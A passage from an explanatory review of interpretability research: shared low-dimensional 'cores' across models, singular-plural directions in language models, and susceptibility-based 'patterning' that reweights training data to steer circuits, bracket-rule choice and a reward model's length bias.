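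Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of the activity h inside the core. To test whether the core is sufficient, Schiffman replaces h with Ph and checks that performance is preserved. To test whether it is necessary, Schiffman replaces h with h − Ph, which removes the core, and checks that performance falls to about chance. Both tests keep or remove the whole core, so they don't show that every direction in it is needed.

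### Markov chains and modular addition

Three one-layer transformers with different initial weights learned to predict the same four-state Markov chain. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activity. Accuracy was 74.8% with either the full activity or the core alone, and fell to between 24% and 26% without the core (chance is 25%). The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions in the three models, but the activity inside them was nearly identical after a change of coordinates.

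Schiffman then fitted a linear rule that predicts a core's next activity from its current activity. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches and rotates the activity, closely matched those of the chain. This is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it appears, because the inputs come from the chain. Any code that represents the four states as points in three dimensions, not all in one plane, would produce the same eigenvalues. The match shows that the core records the state, but not how the model calculates its prediction. Principal component analysis, which uses only the activity, found the same core.

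For addition modulo 53, the core became compact at grokking, when a network starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has learned the training examples. In all three models, a linear rule for moving from one answer to the next consisted of rotations, but the rotations differed between models. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both arrange answers on circles, so this rule doesn't distinguish between them.

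The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with continued weight decay. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed roughly constant, while the number that had to be removed to make the model fail at it rose sharply. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed smaller. The size of a core therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data.

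### One direction for singular and plural

Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. The prompts resembled "The key to the cabinets", in which the subject and the other noun differ in number. In each model, one direction in a late layer largely controlled whether the model assigned higher probability to a singular or a plural verb.

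| Change to the activity | Chance that a plural subject gets a higher plural score than a singular one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the core | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02–0.09 |

Removing the core pushed the scores well below 0.5, so the remaining activity favoured the wrong verb rather than just lacking information about number. It may have matched the verb to the other noun. If so, these models retain something like the linear agreement rule alongside the correct one.

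Positions along the core direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is inevitable because every core separates singular from plural, but the correlation remained positive after Schiffman controlled for the grammatical number of both nouns.

Tracking names was more complicated. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the models used cores at the repeated name and the final word, which together had between 16 and 143 dimensions. On new prompts, keeping only these cores preserved the right answer almost perfectly, and removing both brought performance much closer to chance. When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a linear map taken from another model explained on average 60% of the change in the core at the final word, compared with 77% for the model's own map.

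### What repeated runs reveal about the data

Comparing models trained on the same data with different seeds can show which features don't depend on the seed, but not that the data caused them, because the runs also share an architecture and an optimiser. Extracting a core also doesn't show which kinds of text affect it. Susceptibilities, by contrast, measure how part of a model responds when one kind of data becomes slightly more common.

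Schiffman varied the data for modular addition. The delay between memorising and generalising, estimated from a fitted formula, was about 4,300 training steps with 31 numbers and 890 with 101. Using more numbers also adds training examples, so Schiffman kept 31 numbers and added examples by duplicating the task or giving each number several names. The delay stayed close to the original one for 31 numbers, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

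Looking only for what models share can also hide a bias. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks all trained on the same lists, but only some could sort longer ones. A core common to all the networks might explain how they sort the training lists but omit the part that lets some of them sort longer lists. To measure a preference among algorithms, researchers also need to count how often each solution appears across many runs.

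The language models were trained on different texts, but all of those texts contain a great deal of English in which verbs agree with their subjects. The direction the models share could reflect this pattern in the text, or it could be a natural way for any transformer to represent a choice between two verb forms. Extracting cores from models trained on text with and without particular agreement patterns, as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' filtering experiment, would help tell these explanations apart.

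## Measuring how parts of a model respond to changes in data

Retraining a model on altered text is the most direct way to find out what one kind of text contributes, but each question requires a new training run. Researchers can use less compute by taking one trained model and estimating how its parts would change if one kind of data became slightly more common. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to a small external field. The researcher chooses the parts of the model (usually attention heads) and the kinds of data, but doesn't need a list of candidate algorithms.

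### From a shift in data to a covariance

A trained model has one fixed set of weights, w*. To give it something that can shift, Baker and colleagues consider a cloud of nearby weight settings, in which each setting w has a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

Here L(w) is the average loss on the training data, so settings that predict well are more likely. The other term keeps the cloud close to w*. The researcher chooses nβ and γ, which set the weight of each term.

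To study one head, they vary only that head's weights and record φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*), the resulting rise in loss. Now suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced with another kind, such as computer code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Baker and colleagues show that this equals a covariance within the original cloud:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

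where ΔL is the loss on the added data minus the loss on the usual data. The change in data multiplies each setting's probability by about exp(−nβ h ΔL), so settings that do badly on the added data become less likely. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. If φ and ΔL are unrelated, it stays the same. The losses at many nearby settings are therefore enough to estimate the response, without any retraining.

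The added data can be a single token in a single context. Here is an invented example with four equally likely settings of a head and three tokens. The token columns give ΔL:

| Setting | φ | Token the head helps predict | Token the head suppresses | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Susceptibility | | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

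The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For the first token, that is 7 − 1.5 × 3 = 2.5. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance, so it is −2.5. Disturbing the head makes this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head lowers the token's probability. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before they interpret the signs, so each sign is relative to the other tokens.

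They drew settings from the cloud using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. For single tokens, they ran four chains of 100 draws each. In theory, the susceptibility for a whole text collection is the average of the susceptibilities for its tokens. Separate estimates of the whole-collection susceptibility and the token average had a correlation of 0.958.

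### The local learning coefficient

The average of φ is closely related to the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a solution. Some weight settings near w* have a loss within ε of the trained model's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. A solution with a low λ gives its weights more room to vary and counts as simpler.

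If the loss rises like a parabola in every direction, a model with d weights has λ = d/2. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two weights, u and v, and an error of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the error, so only one direction affects it and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 to λ.

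The usual estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the cloud − loss at w*)

When only one head's weights vary, this is nβ times the average of φ. A head's susceptibility is therefore roughly proportional to the rate at which its λ changes as the data shift. Carroll and colleagues used the same coefficient, λ, to explain why their regression models approached ridge regression before memorising.

### A table of tokens and heads

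Baker and colleagues studied an attention-only transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and about three million weights, trained on part of the Pile. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and made a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's columns:

| Component | Share of variation, layers 1 and 2 | Main contrast between tokens | Heads involved |
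|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings, closing brackets and repeated pairs against word starts and spaces | All, in a similar way |
| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Word endings against repeated pairs | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets against other tokens | Several heads, including three already linked to bracket matching |

A repeated pair of tokens counted only if the second follows the first less than about 5% of the time in ordinary text, which excludes common phrases.

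The second component separated five heads from all the others: two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. Earlier ablation experiments had identified the same five heads as this model's induction circuit, but the calculation used neither that result nor any definition of a repeated pair. The signs of the two groups indicate that the circuit helps predict repeated pairs while the other heads suppress them, and that these roles are reversed for word endings. The component separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four independently trained models the researchers examined.

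This is good evidence that the method can find a circuit no one has named in advance, but the researchers recognised it only because they already knew which heads belonged to it. In an unfamiliar model, they would have had only two groups of heads and two lists of tokens, and would have needed other experiments to learn what the heads do. The third component is harder to interpret. It includes a head that seems to specialise in phrases such as verbs with particles, and its role in bracket matching is unclear.

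Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they removed the head, for the heads and text collections they compared. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information. The result also means that a large susceptibility doesn't show that the head is necessary for the prediction.

### Clusters of similar responses

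Three components can't describe everything a language model has learned. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for groups of tokens that produce similar responses in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They argue that a token's response is a weighted sum of the model's responses to underlying patterns in the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should then have similar responses, even if the tokens differ.

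They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in all, and calculated the response of every attention head to each one. The clustering then worked as follows:

1. Put the heads' responses on a common scale and subtract each token's average across heads.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.
3. Take a random walk along the links from a randomly chosen token, occasionally jumping back to it, and rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
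4. Cut the ranking at the point that gives the best-separated group.
5. Remove that group and start again from another token.

Conductance measures how separate a group is. It is the weight of the links leaving the group divided by the total weight of its members' links. If the members' links have a total weight of 100, and links with a weight of 20 lead outside the group, the conductance is 0.2. The researchers rejected groups with fewer than 20 tokens and groups that included nearly everything the walk had reached.

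The researchers found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication were in a different cluster from those used for emphasis, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Different tokens with the same role also shared a cluster, such as the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand.

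Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters in three ways. They read examples from 30 random clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters. These features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model. Finally, they recalculated conductance using the responses of larger Pythia models (31 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The original clusters were still clearly better separated than random groups of tokens, which had a conductance of about 1.

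The search for new clusters was less successful in the larger models, finding only 241 to 358 in each. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the lower number is more likely due to noisier estimates or a clustering method that works less well with many heads. The clusters also identify only tokens that the model responds to in similar ways, not the steps it uses to predict them.

### Working backwards to the data

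The table gives the change in each part of the model that a small change in data should produce. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation to find the change in data that should produce a desired internal change. If dh lists the changes in the amounts of different kinds of data, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the model's parts, then

dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities, now with a row for each part of the model and a column for each kind of data. There are usually many more kinds of data than parts, so many changes in data would give the same result. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares:

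dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table.

Suppose one head has responses of 2, 1 and 0 to three kinds of data, and the target is a change of 1. With a single row, the formula divides each response by the sum of the squared responses, 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, and multiplies by the target. This gives data changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reach the target because 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. Changing only the first kind of data by 0.5 would also reach the target, but the sum of the squared changes would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. The third kind stays the same because the head doesn't respond to it.

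With several heads, some targets are much harder to reach than others. If the data have only a weak effect on some combination of heads, the formula gives a large change in data, which may be too large for the estimates to remain accurate. If no available kind of data affects that combination, the target cannot be reached.

### Strengthening and weakening the induction circuit

The second component of Baker and colleagues' table pairs the induction circuit with repeated text, so the formula implies reweighting tokens along that component. Wang and Murfet tested this on the same small architecture. They gave tokens with strongly negative values on the component, mostly repeated pairs, a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss. Tokens with positive values kept a weight of 1, and those in between had intermediate weights. They trained four models for each setting.

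With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed similarly.

The results agree with Chen, Luo and Pan's retraining experiments. Unlike those experiments, this one did not reweight random tokens in any of its four settings, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on choosing tokens by susceptibility. Reweighting also had side effects. All the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data than the model trained with normal token weights, and suppressing repeated pairs changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

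In two simpler experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the data by hand instead of using the formula. On a map of the original model's responses, spaces and line breaks formed a long "fin", arranged by how many similar tokens came before them. When the researchers shortened runs of spaces in the training text, the fin lost this order. When they replaced half the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a new fin formed for brackets. These maps show that the responses change with the data, but they don't identify a circuit for counting spaces or brackets.

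### Choosing between two bracket rules

The next experiment addresses algorithmic bias directly. It returns to Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit all the training data:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Training |
| ))(( | Accept | Reject | Test only |

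Models score close to 100% on the test strings if they follow the nesting rule and close to 0% if they follow the counting rule.

Both rules can reach a training loss of zero, so the loss term drops out of the Bayesian formula that Carroll and colleagues used, and the odds between the two solutions depend mainly on their λ values:

log(odds of A over B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

With n = 200,000 training strings, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 would be about 200,000 times as likely, if we ignore the smaller terms in the theory. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to raise the λ of one rule relative to the other. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula reduces to giving more weight to strings that raise that rule's λ more than the other's.

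To find such strings, they measured the responses of 30 of Li and colleagues' models to 1,024 training strings. They then compared the three models with the highest test scores with the three with the lowest, and identified two types of string:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). These should raise the λ of the nesting rule.
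- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in ))(()). These should raise the λ of the counting rule.

Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training data doesn't reveal which rule is intended. The researchers generated thousands of new examples of each type, used them to replace some of the other rejected strings, and trained 100 models on each dataset:

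| Training data | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Adding "almost nested" strings led every model to the counting rule. As predicted, these strings raised λ in models that followed the nesting rule and left it nearly unchanged in the others. Adding "almost equal" strings made the nesting rule more common, but not for the predicted reason. These strings lowered λ in all the models, and most in those that followed the nesting rule, although they were expected to raise the λ of the counting rule. The difference in λ between the rules still moved in the intended direction.

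Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for an estimate based on tiny changes. The added strings made up about 18% of the "almost nested" dataset and 36% of the other. They also think that "almost nested" strings had the stronger effect because they are rarer. About 500 in 100,000 random strings are "almost nested", compared with about 3,700 that are "almost equal".

The experiment tests the general idea more than the exact formula, because the researchers had to turn the measurements into descriptions of strings. For the "almost equal" type, they skipped the most extreme strings because they couldn't see what those strings had in common. They also needed models that already followed each rule. Someone who has never seen a model use the nesting rule couldn't discover it from susceptibilities measured near a counting solution.

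### A nine-billion-parameter reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a fault in a much larger model, a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Reward models score answers and are trained on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. They often give higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted answers, whatever their content. The researchers used the benchmark RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. The better answer is longer or more formatted than the worse one on easy questions, similar in style on normal questions, and shorter or less formatted on hard questions.

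They measured how each training pair affected the loss at each level, then asked the formula for weights that would make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. A second version set separate targets for five subject areas, or 15 targets in all. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Test | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
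| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard questions fell from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. It didn't become better at judging content, since accuracy on normal questions fell slightly. Accuracy fell in both versions on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check because the targets came from RM-Bench.

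The same weights also worked for Gemma 2 2B and 27B, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, without being recalculated. This suggests that they reflect properties of the training pairs and not only of the model that Wang and colleagues measured. When performance on some safety questions collapsed, the researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. The experiment is the best evidence so far that the method works at scale, but it covers preference training, which comes after pretraining. It also targets benchmark losses instead of attention heads, so it shows a change in behaviour without identifying a change in circuits.

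### Sampling, training and cost

All these estimates depend on sampling weights close to those of the trained model, and Baker and colleagues name the quality of that sampling as the main limitation. Ji and colleagues found that, in Pythia-1B, the sampler's usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull towards w* strong enough to prevent this dominated the results, so the samples no longer carried information about the loss.

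They therefore restricted their own samples to settings that preserve the model's predictions, and compared the shape of the loss with a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified through interventions alone. The comparison covered all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 points in training. Changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's effect on predictions, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to λ was more specific to individual components but did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. This test concerns λ and the steepness of the loss, not susceptibilities, but it gives reason to be cautious about inferring a circuit's development from either measure.

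Even with perfect sampling, a susceptibility describes an average over hypothetical weight settings, whereas ordinary training follows one path. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that this average does not describe what the network does when training continues, and that there is no repeated run to show how much the response would vary. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between gradient training and Bayesian theory is a hypothesis. Their retraining results support it, but training on the original bracket data produced models of both kinds. The theory would predict nearly all of one kind unless the two rules have almost the same λ, so initial weights and the order of examples probably affect the outcome in ways the theory leaves out.

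The estimates are also only first-order, so they assume that doubling the change in data doubles the response. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also estimates responses at data distributions other than the training one, which could help show where this assumption fails. Wang and Murfet propose adjusting the data repeatedly during training instead of making one large change at the start, but they have not yet tested this.

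Cost limits how often researchers can repeat such checks. Measuring all the attention heads at one point in training costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, according to Baker and colleagues. Measuring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model once, so in that case retraining the model many times on altered data would have taken less computation.
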